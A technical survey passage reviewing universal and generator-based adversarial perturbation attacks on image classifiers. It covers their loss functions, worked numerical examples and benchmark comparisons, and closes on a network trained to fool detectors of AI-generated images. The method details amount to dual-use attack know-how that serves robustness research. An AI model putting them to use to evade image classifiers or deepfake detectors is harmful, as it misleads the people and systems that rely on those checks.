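The easiest universal perturbation may push every image towards the same label. With ten equally common classes, this can change at most 90% of labels, since a tenth of the images already have that label. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is 99.9%, so using a single label barely lowers the attack's maximum success rate.

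Most of the results below are fooling rates, the share of images whose predicted label changes. This differs slightly from the attack success rate because it includes label changes on images the classifier already got wrong.

### Universal Adversarial Networks

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, called their generator a universal adversarial network (UAN). Its input is 100 numbers from a normal distribution, and its untargeted loss is

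loss = max( log p_c − max{log pᵢ : i ≠ c}, 0 ) + 4 · ‖δ‖

where p is the list of class probabilities for x + δ. If the original label has a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the first term is ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25. A difference between two log probabilities is the same as the difference between the two logits, so this is the misclassification term of the CW attack with κ = 0.

Hayes and Danezis enforce the budget by multiplying the generator's output by a scaling factor. They start at a tenth of the permitted size and enlarge the perturbation whenever training stalls. The limit is 4% of the image's norm, equivalent to 10 in L∞ or, on ImageNet, 2,000 in L2. A 224 × 224 ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an L2 length of 2,000 allows a change of about 5 in every value, or larger changes in fewer values.

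The penalty 4 · ‖δ‖ may have little effect on training. If the attacker recomputes the scaling factor for each output, every perturbation has the same norm, so the penalty is constant and can't influence what the generator learns.

On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget of 10, the UAN caused error rates on held-out images of 66.6% for VGG-19, 85.1% for ResNet-101 and 75.0% for DenseNet, compared with 57.2%, 76.0% and 67.9% for the iterative method from 2016. Under the L2 budget, the older method did better on held-out images in four of six comparisons, so Hayes and Danezis's claim that they consistently outperform earlier attacks holds only for L∞.

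They also trained a UAN on one fixed noise vector, so that the generator produced only a single perturbation. The error rates stayed within one percentage point of those with varying noise. Learning to produce many perturbations therefore barely weakened the attack.

### Generative Adversarial Perturbations

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) proposed GAP in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. The generator is an image-to-image network, like AdvGAN's, and its input is an image-sized pattern of uniform random noise, drawn once and then kept fixed. One of its untargeted losses is −log H, where H is the cross-entropy between the target model's output and the correct label. Doubling H lowers this loss by 0.69 whether H rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 4 to 8, so the generator gains little by making an existing mistake worse. The other untargeted loss pushes each image towards the class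 to which the target model assigns the lowest probability.

GAP multiplies the generator's output by

min( 1, ε / ‖G(z)‖ )

Suppose the budget is 10 in L∞ and the generator outputs (25, −10, 5, 0) for a four-pixel image. The largest value is 25, so the factor is 10/25 = 0.4 and the perturbation becomes (10, −4, 2, 0). Clipping each pixel separately would have given (10, −10, 5, 0). Scaling preserves the pattern, but a single extreme pixel shrinks all the others, so the generator has to learn to spread its output evenly to use the whole budget. If the largest value is only 6, the factor is 1 and the perturbation stays as it is. (A UAN could enlarge it to 10.)

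With an L∞ budget of 10 on ImageNet, GAP's fooling rates were 83.7% for VGG-16, 80.1% for VGG-19 and 82.7% for Inception v3. With an L2 budget of 2,000, they were 93.9% for VGG-16 and 94.9% for VGG-19. The L2 rate for ResNet-152 was only 79.5%, compared with 88.5% for the iterative method. The L2 perturbation for VGG-16 contains a bird-like shape in one corner, whereas the L∞ perturbations cover the whole image.

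GAP can also generate universal perturbations that make a classifier output a chosen label. With one fixed pattern per target class, Inception v3 output the target for 52.0% of images on average over ten random classes, and for 74.1% when the target was "soccer ball". The patterns resembled the target class. Hayes and Danezis found the same in their targeted attacks, where perturbations for "golf ball" had a visible golf-ball texture.

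### GAP with an image as input

In GAP's second version, the generator receives the image instead of noise and outputs a perturbation for that image. The scaling and losses are unchanged. Using the image as input raised the average success rate of targeted attacks on Inception v3 from 52.0% to 89.1% at the same L∞ budget of 10. The generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image.

Untargeted attacks gained less consistently from using the image. At that budget, the image-dependent generator fooled Inception v3 98.3% of the time and VGG-19 84.1% of the time, both better than the universal version. On VGG-16 its rate was 80.8%, three points below the universal version. A generator that receives the image could ignore it and output the universal pattern, so the lower VGG-16 result must reflect imperfect training or the limits of the generator.

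Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. They attacked the FCN-8s network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 2,975 training and 500 validation images. In the targeted attack, the generator had to make the network output the same chosen label map for every scene. They measured success as the percentage of pixels that received the label the attacker wanted.

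| Attack | L∞ = 5 | L∞ = 10 | L∞ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier iterative method, universal | 80.3 | 91.0 | 96.3 |
| GAP, universal | 79.5 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| GAP, image-dependent | 87.0 | 96.3 | 98.2 |

The universal version performs about as well as the iterative method. All the rates may be slightly inflated, because street scenes tend to have road at the bottom and sky at the top, so some pixels may match the target map before any attack.

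For untargeted attacks on segmentation models, Poursaeed and colleagues measured mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. At L∞ = 10, the universal perturbation reduced this to 4.0% and the image-dependent one to 2.1%. Adapting the attack to segmentation required little change beyond a loss that covers every pixel.

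### The diversity loss and collapse to one pattern

A generator that takes random noise should be able to output many different perturbations, but a fooling loss doesn't require variety. If one pattern fools the classifier best, the generator minimises its loss by always producing that pattern, whatever the noise. This resembles mode collapse in ordinary GANs.

*NAG* (network for adversary generation; Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) added a loss term to prevent it. Its generator takes ten numbers between −1 and 1, and its last layer converts each raw value v to 10 · tanh(v). A raw value of 0.5 becomes 4.6 and a raw value of 25 becomes 10. This keeps every pixel within the L∞ budget of 10, and because the function acts on each value separately, limiting one pixel doesn't affect its neighbours.

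Each training step has four parts:

1. Run a batch of clean images through the target model and record its labels.
2. Generate a different perturbation for each image, add it, and run the batch through the model again.
3. Shuffle the perturbations so that every image gets a new one, and run the batch a third time.
4. Update the generator with the fooling loss from the second run and the diversity loss, which compares the second and third.

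For one image, the combined loss is

loss = −log(1 − p_c) − λ · d(p, p′)

where p and p′ are the model's class probabilities for the same image under the two perturbations, and d is the cosine distance between them. When the original label's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the first term falls from 2.30 to 0.11. Suppose both perturbations give the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Then d is 0, as it would be for a generator that had collapsed. If the second gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) instead, d is 0.74 and the loss falls by that amount when λ = 1. The generator therefore does better with perturbations that cause different mistakes.

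Mopuri and colleagues measured diversity as the number of labels that account for 95% of the classifier's predictions on perturbed images. For the VGG-F network, this number was 257 with NAG and 173 with the iterative method. However, the NAG figure comes from averaging over ten perturbations. Ten perturbations that each favoured a few labels could produce a long combined list, so the figure doesn't measure how varied the mistakes from any one perturbation are.

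Changing λ gives clearer evidence that the diversity term has an effect. On ResNet-50, λ = 0.1 gave a fooling rate of 89.0% and 253 labels, λ = 1 gave 86.6% and 315, and λ = 10 gave 76.3% and 348. The fooling rate fell as diversity rose, but only slightly at λ = 1. The experiment didn't include λ = 0, so it doesn't establish how badly the generator would collapse without the term. UANs have no diversity loss, yet their outputs for different noise vectors remained distinguishable, with a structural similarity of at most 0.8 (1 means identical).

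The next table compares results on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 10. The figures are percentages, and NAG's are averages over 100 perturbations.

| Method | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, 2016 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| UAN | not reported | 84.6 | 80.9 | 88.1 |
| GAP | 83.7 | 80.1 | not reported | not reported |
| NAG | 77.6 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 87.2 |

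No generator is best in every case, and NAG did slightly worse than the iterative method on VGG-16. Hayes and Danezis trained on 40,000 images, while Mopuri and colleagues used 10,000. Hayes and Danezis tried to reproduce NAG without its source code and failed, so their comparison relies on the figures Mopuri and colleagues reported.

### A fixed classifier instead of a discriminator

AdvGAN trains a discriminator to make its adversarial images look real, but UAN, GAP and NAG do not train one and rely on the perturbation budget to keep the change inconspicuous. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminator's loss to GAP and got worse results. One likely reason is that a universal perturbation puts the same pattern on every altered image, which a discriminator could easily learn to recognise, and the generator would then have to weaken that pattern.

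In NAG, as Mopuri and colleagues describe it, the target model replaces the discriminator. It supplies gradients as a discriminator would, but its weights never change. The generator therefore minimises a single fixed loss, which avoids the instability of GAN training.

These generators are adversarial because they produce adversarial examples, but the classifier they attack doesn't change in response. The literature uses the term "generative adversarial network" loosely. Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, use it for their model, although the model uses GAP's noise input, scaling and losses and trains against a fixed classifier. They add a loss that keeps the classifier's attribution map, which highlights the most influential parts of an image, the same as before the attack. This would make the attack harder to notice for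 a defender who inspects these maps.

Hayes and Danezis came closer to a true contest between generator and classifier. They trained a UAN against a CIFAR-10 classifier, retrained the classifier on the resulting examples, then trained a new UAN against it, repeating this for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the classifier resisted nearly all the old perturbations, but a new UAN could still find others that fooled it. The attack's success fell by only about 25% over the 20 rounds and had levelled off by the end.

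### Generators compared with direct optimisation

An attacker who adjusts the pixel values of δ directly can produce any perturbation that a generator can output, so the best possible directly optimised perturbation is at least as strong as the best generated one. A generator can still help if it makes a good perturbation easier to find, but only experiments can show whether it does.

*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares direct optimisation with generator training on ImageNet, using the same losses, data and L∞ budget of 10 for both. With an ordinary cross-entropy loss, direct optimisation fooled the target models 94% of the time on average, and the generator 99%. When perturbations computed on ResNet-50 were tested on four networks not used in training, direct optimisation succeeded 60% of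 the time and the generator 78%.

The generator in these tests received each image as input, which may explain its apparent advantage. Weng and colleagues count it as universal because one trained generator serves all images, but it isn't universal by the usual definition. Even with the extra information, it did worse than direct optimisation in targeted attacks, with an average success rate of 69% against 77% under the same kind of loss.

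*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer test, comparing GAP's universal version with direct methods at an L∞ budget of 10/255. SPGD is plain gradient ascent on δ over small batches of images. DM-UAP, the paper's own method, first adjusts the model's weights and the images to make the correct label more secure, then updates δ against this harder target. The table gives fooling rates in per cent on the network under attack, first with 10,000 training images and then with 500.

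| Target model | GAP | SPGD | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.6 → 84.0 | 96.3 → 89.2 | 97.2 → 96.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 80.2 → 33.3 | 86.1 → 55.4 | 93.3 → 88.1 |
| VGG-16 | 84.6 → 57.8 | 92.8 → 73.1 | 98.4 → 96.8 |
| VGG-19 | 82.3 → 60.8 | 92.9 → 65.5 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 73.8 → 46.7 | 90.3 → 18.9 | 92.9 → 83.9 |

With 10,000 images, even the simplest direct method beats GAP on all five networks. GAP beats that method only on ResNet-152 with 500 images. GAP does a little better against networks other than the one used to compute the perturbation. With perturbations computed on GoogLeNet, GAP averaged 65.3% over all five networks, compared with 62.8% for SPGD and 73.9% for DM-UAP. Zhang and colleagues also list NAG, using the rates from its own paper. NAG averages 87.1% on the networks it attacked directly, compared with 95.9% for DM-UAP.

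Studies differ on how much data an attacker needs. Weng and colleagues found that 100 images were enough, while NAG's fooling rate on ResNet-152 rose from 61.5% with 1,000 images to 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. Training time may explain part of the difference. With the 20 passes and batches of 125 that Zhang and colleagues used, 10,000 images give 1,600 updates and 500 images give 80. Training longer on the 500 images might have narrowed the gap.

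Zhang and colleagues also placed purifiers in front of the five networks. With DiffPure, the average fooling rate was 37.8% for SPGD, 37.8% for a stronger direct attack and 39.7% for DM-UAP. Under JPEG compression, the rates for the same attacks ranged from 67.7% to 80.1%. Because attacks of different strength gave nearly the same rate with DiffPure, much of that rate probably comes from the purification itself changing the predicted labels. The attacks appear to have been designed without taking the purifier into account, so a universal perturbation designed against it could fool the networks more often.

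Almost all of this evidence concerns convolutional networks from the 2010s. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent findings that universal perturbations designed for such networks have limitations on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *LAMP* (2026) targets newer models that take several images and text together. It learns universal perturbations on one such model, tests them on others, and reports an average gain of about 19.5% over earlier methods.

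## Training generators whose perturbations fool unseen models

Some universal perturbations also fool networks other than the one used to compute them. Since 2019, researchers have trained generators mainly to produce perturbations that transfer this way. The attacker trains the generator against a surrogate classifier and never queries the target model, whereas AdvGAN's black-box attack needs the target's outputs during training. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) compared seven such attacks. The best one fooled four ordinary convolutional networks at least 98% of the time and a vision transformer 53.5% of the time. Against an adversarially trained network, it barely outperformed an attack that hardly transfers.

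### Overfitting to one surrogate

As with AdvGAN's static distillation, a generator trained against a fixed surrogate can exploit weaknesses that the target doesn't share. Suppose the surrogate is the four-pixel classifier with weights 1, −2, 1.5 and −0.5, and the target has weights 1.5, 1, −1 and −1. The perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) lowers the surrogate's score by 0.5, the most an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows, but lowers the target's score by only 0.05. The two models' weights have opposite signs on the middle pixels, so changing those pixels raises the target's score by 0.2 and offsets most of the 0.25 reduction from the outer pixels.

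Changing only the outer pixels, by (−0.1, 0, 0, 0.1), lowers the surrogate's score by 0.15 and the target's by 0.25. This perturbation is five times as effective on the target as the other one, but a loss computed from the surrogate's score favours the other one.

Training the generator to disrupt a network's features instead of its class scores may help the perturbations fool unseen models. The last layers of a network turn its features into class scores in a way that is specific to that network. Earlier layers respond to edges, textures and shapes that many networks learn from photographs, so damaging those features may harm any model that relies on them. However, the surrogate may also respond to features that other models ignore, and a loss that treats all features alike doesn't separate these from the shared ones.

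The choice of features can greatly affect how well iterative attacks transfer to unseen models. Wang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception v3. MI-FGSM, which resembles PGD but follows a running average of the gradients, fooled it 37.4% of the time. ILA, which increases the feature difference at one middle layer, succeeded 33.4% of the time. BFA, which is designed to separate features specific to the ResNet-50 from widely shared ones, succeeded 84.8% of the time.

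### The relativistic loss

GAP and similar generators are trained on the surrogate's output for the perturbed image alone. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, compare it with the output for the clean image. If a and a′ are the surrogate's logits for the clean and perturbed images, and y is the clean image's label, their generator maximises

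−log( exp(a′ᵧ − aᵧ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) )

This is the usual cross-entropy applied to the change in each logit. It grows when the perturbation lowers the logit of class y relative to the others. Later papers call the method CDA, for cross-domain attack.

Suppose there are three classes, the clean logits are (6, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. The surrogate gives that class a probability of 0.991, so at the start of training the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to its logit is only 0.009. The relativistic loss uses the changes in the logits, which are all zero at first, so each class has a probability of ⅓ and the gradient is 0.667. Once the perturbation has moved the logits to (4, 3, 0), the gradient is 0.279 for the cross-entropy and 0.984 for the relativistic loss. The generator therefore learns much more from confidently classified images with the relativistic loss than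 with the cross-entropy.

The relativistic loss can't affect the classifier's confidence on clean images, because the classifier's weights are fixed and its clean logits don't depend on the generator. Naseer and colleagues also say that the loss keeps this confidence high, but the larger gradients better explain the results. With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as the training images, the loss raised fooling rates on four other ImageNet networks by 7 to 9 percentage points. On DenseNet-121, for example, the rate rose from 66.5% to 75.2%.

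Training on paintings works because the method needs no labels. A painting may not belong to any ImageNet class, but the surrogate assigns it one anyway, and the generator can learn to change that prediction. In this experiment, only the generator's training images come from another domain, since the surrogate and the targets were all trained on ImageNet.

A harder test used ChexNet, a chest X-ray classifier, as the surrogate. In this test, the attacker had neither ImageNet photographs nor an ImageNet classifier. The figures are fooling rates in per cent on ImageNet validation images, with an L∞ budget of 10 on a 0–255 scale.

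| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |

The generator trained on X-rays did only four points better than random noise against ResNet-50. The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% at the same perturbation budget for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. That figure evidently depends on using an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate.

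### Feature distance

Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (LTP), a method from 2021, ignores the surrogate's output and trains the generator to maximise

‖f_l(x) − f_l(x′)‖²

where f_l(x) is the surrogate's response to the image x at a middle layer l. The attacker picks the layer by checking transfer to another available model. A related method, BIA, minimises the cosine similarity between the two sets of features instead. Cosine similarity depends only on direction. If an image's features shrink from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2), the squared distance is 6.25, but the cosine similarity is still 1, its value for identical features.

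In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) tested several of these methods on 41 ImageNet models. Their own method, also called NAT, attacks a single neuron. Every generator used a VGG-16 surrogate and an L∞ budget of 10 on a 0–255 scale. The table gives average fooling rates, in per cent, on 5,000 validation images.

| Method | What the loss compares | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient networks |
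|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Output | 59.2 | 16.0 | 27.2 |
| CDA | Output, relative to the clean image | 60.9 | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| BIA | All features in a layer, by direction | 64.8 | 18.9 | 32.7 |
| LTP | All features in a layer, by distance | 71.5 | 15.5 | 35.4 |
| NAT | One neuron, by distance | 84.0 | 25.0 | 53.6 |

LTP beats CDA by more than ten points on convolutional networks and by about one point on the hybrid group, but loses to it on transformers. These results strongly support attacking a whole layer's features only when the target resembles the surrogate. Even then, the training loss may not explain the whole difference, because Nakka and Alahi used the original researchers' released generators for every earlier method except GAP.

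### One generator for each neuron

Nakka and Alahi noticed that LTP and BIA put nearly the same circular texture on every image. They examined the VGG-16 layer that LTP attacks, calling each of its 512 channels a neuron. LTP changed one neuron strongly and a handful moderately, while about 83% barely responded. Synthetic images designed to activate the eight most affected neurons showed the same kind of circular pattern. If the target model doesn't depend on that pattern, the perturbation may have little effect.

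The squared distance in LTP's loss may be partly responsible. Changing one neuron by 10 adds 100 to the distance, while changing four neurons by 4 each, a larger total change, adds only 64. The generator can therefore produce a large distance by mainly changing whichever neuron is easiest to move.

NAT (neuron attack for transferability) trains a separate generator for each neuron j, using LTP's loss on that neuron alone:

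maximise ‖f_lʲ(x) − f_lʲ(x′)‖²

Nakka and Alahi first trained 512 generators for 15 minutes each (128 hours in total) on about 3% of the ImageNet training set. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled DenseNet-121, then trained the top 40 on the full training set.

The abstract reports gains of "over 14%" across models and 4% across domains. The 14% matches NAT's average gain over LTP on the 41 targets, about 14.5 percentage points, when the attacker submits only the top-ranked generator's image. The 4% comes from nine classifiers of bird species, aircraft and cars. Their average accuracy was 90.8% without an attack, 50.1% under LTP, 44.1% under a frequency-based method called FACL and 40.9% under NAT. NAT's gain over FACL is 3.1 points in the table and 3.5 in the text, so the abstract's 4% is somewhat high.

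These results don't quite confirm the explanation behind NAT. Nakka and Alahi criticise LTP for disturbing too few neurons, but each NAT generator targets only one. With a single image, NAT's advantage must come mainly from targeting a better neuron, since its loss doesn't reward disturbing more neurons. One of the 40 generators performed best on 23 of the 41 targets, which suggests that some features are much more widely shared than others.

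Choosing that neuron required a second model, DenseNet-121, which was also one of the 41 targets. Ranking the neurons with VGG-16 instead lowered success within 40 attempts by less than two percentage points in each group. This is only weak evidence that the single-attempt results would change as little, because they depend most on the ranking.

With ten attempts per image, NAT fooled the convolutional networks 93.9% of the time and the transformers 44.9%. The attack counts as successful if any of the ten images works, so the attacker needs either feedback from the target or the ability to submit several images. The earlier methods had only one attempt per image, so comparing NAT with ten LTP generators trained on different layers would have been fairer.

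### Edited gradients and self-supervised features

GE-AdvGAN, from 2024, changes the gradient that updates the generator. Normally the update depends on how the surrogate's loss responds to each pixel of x′, combined with how the generator's weights affect those pixels:

∇_θ loss = Jᵀ · ∇ₓ′ loss

J is the Jacobian of the generator's output with respect to its weights θ. GE-AdvGAN makes several copies of x′ with altered frequencies, which changes the balance between broad shading and fine detail. It then uses the sign of the gradient across these copies in place of the second factor. In outline, with Tᵢ as the i-th alteration, that factor becomes

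sign( Σᵢ ∇ₓ′ loss(Tᵢ(x′)) )

Suppose brightening a pixel helps the attack on the original x′, where the gradient is 0.5, but hurts it on three altered copies, where each gradient is −0.3. Ordinary training would brighten the pixel, while the edited gradient darkens it. The hope is that a change that works on many versions of an image depends less on features specific to one surrogate model.

DSVA gets its training signal from two vision transformers that learned without class labels. One, DINO, supplies features that describe an image's overall structure, and the other, MAE, supplies features that describe local detail. The generator learns to make both sets of features differ from those of the clean image. Leaving out any weights, its loss has the form

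cos( DINO(x), DINO(x′) ) + cos( MAE(x), MAE(x′) )

The generator lowers this loss by turning the features away from their original direction. Training doesn't require a label or a classifier's decision boundary.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The targets were four convolutional networks, four networks listed as vision transformers, and five defences. One defence, randomised smoothing, classifies noisy copies of an image and combines the results.

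The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column shows results for an iterative form of FGSM (I-FGSM), with perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 surrogate. I-FGSM is a useful baseline because it fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers poorly to other models.

| Target | CDA | LTP | GE-AdvGAN | DSVA | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 99.6 |
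| VGG-16 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 36.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 33.6 |
| Inception v3 | 95.9 | 98.8 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 17.7 |
| ViT | 38.3 | 53.5 | 18.1 | 56.3 | 7.5 |
| PiT | 44.6 | 69.7 | 12.1 | 36.5 | 11.7 |
| Visformer | 91.6 | 98.4 | 37.8 | 66.1 | 14.4 |
| Swin | 68.7 | 94.1 | 27.0 | 53.1 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial training | 42.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
| HGD | 94.8 | 97.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 5.9 |
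| Randomised smoothing | 31.3 | 29.4 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 26.2 |
| NRP | 70.8 | 69.8 | 59.8 | 15.3 | 42.3 |
| DiffPure | 32.5 | 26.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 8.7 |
| Average | 69.6 | 75.1 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 27.7 |

The benchmark doesn't specify which surrogate model the generators were trained against. Its default is ResNet-50, which is consistent with the results for CDA and LTP. But GE-AdvGAN and DSVA did much worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, which would be odd if they had been trained against a ResNet-50. DSVA's training signal comes from DINO and MAE, so all of its rows may be tests of transfer. The averages are therefore only a rough guide to which method is best.

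ViT and PiT are the hardest undefended networks to fool. DSVA's transformer features helped less against them than might be expected. DSVA beat LTP by three points on ViT but trailed it by 33 points on PiT, 32 on Visformer and 41 on Swin.

Adversarial training held up even better than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, so their rates include ordinary classification errors. I-FGSM hardly transfers to other targets, yet it scored 39.7% against adversarial training, and another generator, ADA, scored 38.4%. The adversarially trained network probably mislabels more than a third of clean images, so LTP's perturbations may account for only a few points of its 41.1%. The same reasoning applies to randomised smoothing, where I-FGSM scored 26.2% and LTP 29.4%.

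Targeted attacks avoid most of this problem because a network rarely assigns the attacker's chosen label by accident. The strongest targeted generator in the benchmark, M3D, trains against two classifiers and also reduces the disagreement between them. It produced the chosen label for 89.2% of images on VGG-16 and 32.5% on ViT. It succeeded 0.2% of the time against adversarial training, 0.4% against randomised smoothing and 1.7% against DiffPure.

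DiffPure nearly reverses the ranking of the untargeted generators. LTP has the highest average success rate but fooled DiffPure only 26.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for DSVA and 45.3% for GE-AdvGAN. Ordinary classification errors can't explain much of these success rates, since I-FGSM scored only 8.7%. The results for NRP are harder to interpret because its designers reported at least 94% accuracy under attacks from trained generators, while CDA succeeded 70.8% of the time here. The classifiers behind the purifier may differ, but the gap is too large to rely on either figure alone.

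Wang and colleagues also tested iterative attacks on the same images and targets with the same budget. The results are comparable only if the generator was also trained against a ResNet-50, which is plausible for LTP. If so, LTP's average success of 78.9% on the four networks listed as transformers compares with 22.8% for MI-FGSM, 73.5% for BFA and 81.6% for MEF, the strongest gradient-based attack. OPS, which averages over many random transformations of the input, reached 94.8%. On this evidence, a good generator transfers about as well as the better iterative attacks but not as well as the best.

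Attackers can also combine the two approaches, which is why Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks from different categories directly.

### Budgets, architectures and defences

A larger perturbation budget raises transfer rates without improving the method. With ChexNet as the surrogate, generators trained on comics fooled VGG-19 48.5% of the time at a budget of 10, 67.8% at 16 and 87.9% at 32. Random noise fooled it 23.6%, 33.8% and 61.1% of the time at the same budgets. Although the generators' fooling rate almost doubled, their advantage over noise was 25 points at the smallest budget and 27 at the largest.

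CDA and LTP also did far better in the 2026 benchmark than in Nakka and Alahi's tests a year earlier. The first figure in each cell comes from the earlier tests, which used a VGG-16 surrogate and a budget of 10/255, and the second comes from the benchmark, which used a budget of 16/255.

| Target | CDA (%) | LTP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 16.8 → 38.3 | 11.7 → 53.5 |
| Swin | 18.9 → 68.7 | 17.9 → 94.1 |
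| Visformer | 44.0 → 91.6 | 44.6 → 98.4 |

The budget explains only part of the difference. The surrogates and the versions of the target models may also differ, and the earlier tests counted changed labels rather than wrong ones. LTP's reported success rate on Swin is either 18% or 94%, depending on the setting.

Average fooling rates also depend on which architectures they include. Wang and colleagues list Visformer, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, as a transformer, while Nakka and Alahi class it as a hybrid. In Nakka and Alahi's tests, NAT fooled Visformer 71.1% of the time, but it fooled the larger of two ViTs only 18.1% of the time and the smaller 18.0%, slightly below BIA's rates on both ViTs. Including a few models like Visformer in an average for transformers would make transfer to transformers look much easier than it is.

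The nine bird, aircraft and car classifiers have a similar limitation because, as Nakka and Alahi note, they all derive from ResNets. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that models with similar internal responses are likely to share adversarial examples, and they recommend testing a model with both similar and dissimilar surrogates. They report no new experiments, but their argument fits the much lower rates on transformers than on convolutional networks.

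Some averages include results on the surrogate model. In the benchmark, I-FGSM's average success rate of 27.7% includes its 99.6% success on the ResNet-50 used to produce the examples. Without that result, the average is 21.7%.

Weak defences can have the same effect. HGD is one of the benchmark's five defences, but LTP fooled it 97.3% of the time, about as often as it fooled an undefended convolutional network. An attack can therefore get a respectable average against defences while having little success against adversarially trained models.

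The choice of model weights and the format of the adversarial examples can also favour the attacker. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer released weights for ResNets, which are more robust because their training varied the images more. They also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, since a real attacker usually has to submit a file. They found that several recent gradient attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method, when all ran under the same conditions.

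### Optimising a latent code

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use an existing generative model and train no new network. They encode an image with the auto-encoder from Stable Diffusion, which compresses it into a smaller array of numbers called a latent code, z. The attack then changes z and decodes it to get the adversarial example x′ = Dec(z). For each image, it minimises

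−average over t of ℓ( C(t(x′)), y ) + 10 · average over pixels of max( 0, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| − 16/255 )

The first term raises the surrogate C's loss on randomly resized and cropped versions t(x′), so that the attack still works after ordinary preprocessing. The second term penalises pixels that change by more than 16/255. The attack takes 150 steps and smooths the change in z every ten steps. The decoder tends to turn small changes in z into smooth, broad changes in the image, which Shaar and colleagues expect to transfer better than fine-grained noise.

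The next table gives average success rates in per cent on nine undefended networks, including the surrogate, and on five defences.

| Surrogate | Latent attack, undefended | Best other attack, undefended | Latent attack, defended | Best other attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9 | 83.4 | 70.8 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4 | 90.6 | 74.0 | 53.5 |
| VGG-16 | 98.4 | 79.3 | 87.5 | 53.2 |

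With the ResNet-50 surrogate, the latent attack fooled ViT-B/16 in 71.3% of cases, compared with 49.5% for BFA. With the same surrogate, it fooled DiffPure in 63.9% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the next best attack.

The attacks didn't all have the same budget, however. The latent attack enforces its limit only through a weak penalty. If every pixel exceeds the limit by 4/255, the penalty is about 0.16, while the surrogate's loss is 4.6 once the correct label's probability has fallen to 1%. The image-quality figures show that the attack exceeds the limit. Its mean peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the change grows, is 22.26 dB, corresponding to a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel. An attack that kept every pixel within 16 levels would have a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB.

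Part of the change comes from the auto-encoder. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack changes it by about 13 levels on average (again judging by PSNR) and gives a "success rate" of 10.2%. Stronger attacks in this family are also more visible. When Shaar and colleagues left out the smoothing, average success with the ResNet-50 surrogate rose from 89.9% to 98.2%, and the PSNR fell to 19.76 dB.

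In a study with eight participants, people judged 19.0% of the latent attack's images to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of clean images. The figure was 19.2% for GI-FGSM, a pixel-based attack, and 11.5% for P2FA. People can evidently notice many perturbations at a budget of 16/255, so the success rates in this literature shouldn't be read as rates for invisible changes.

### Transfer between sources of synthetic images

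In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (October 2026) tested a trained attack network on detectors that tell AI-made pictures from real photographs. This setting separates two kinds of transfer, to pictures from an unfamiliar image model and to an unfamiliar detector, which can also occur together.

Their network, Tricker, takes an AI-made picture x and outputs a slightly altered version x̃. It minimises

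−α · log D_real(x̃) + β · RMSE(x, x̃)

where D_real is the surrogate detector's probability that the picture is real, and RMSE is the root-mean-square change per pixel. (The paper writes the first term as a KL divergence, which reduces to this form when the desired output is certainty.) The study covered four detectors and five image models, including BigGAN and two versions of Stable Diffusion, with 4,000 training pictures from each model.

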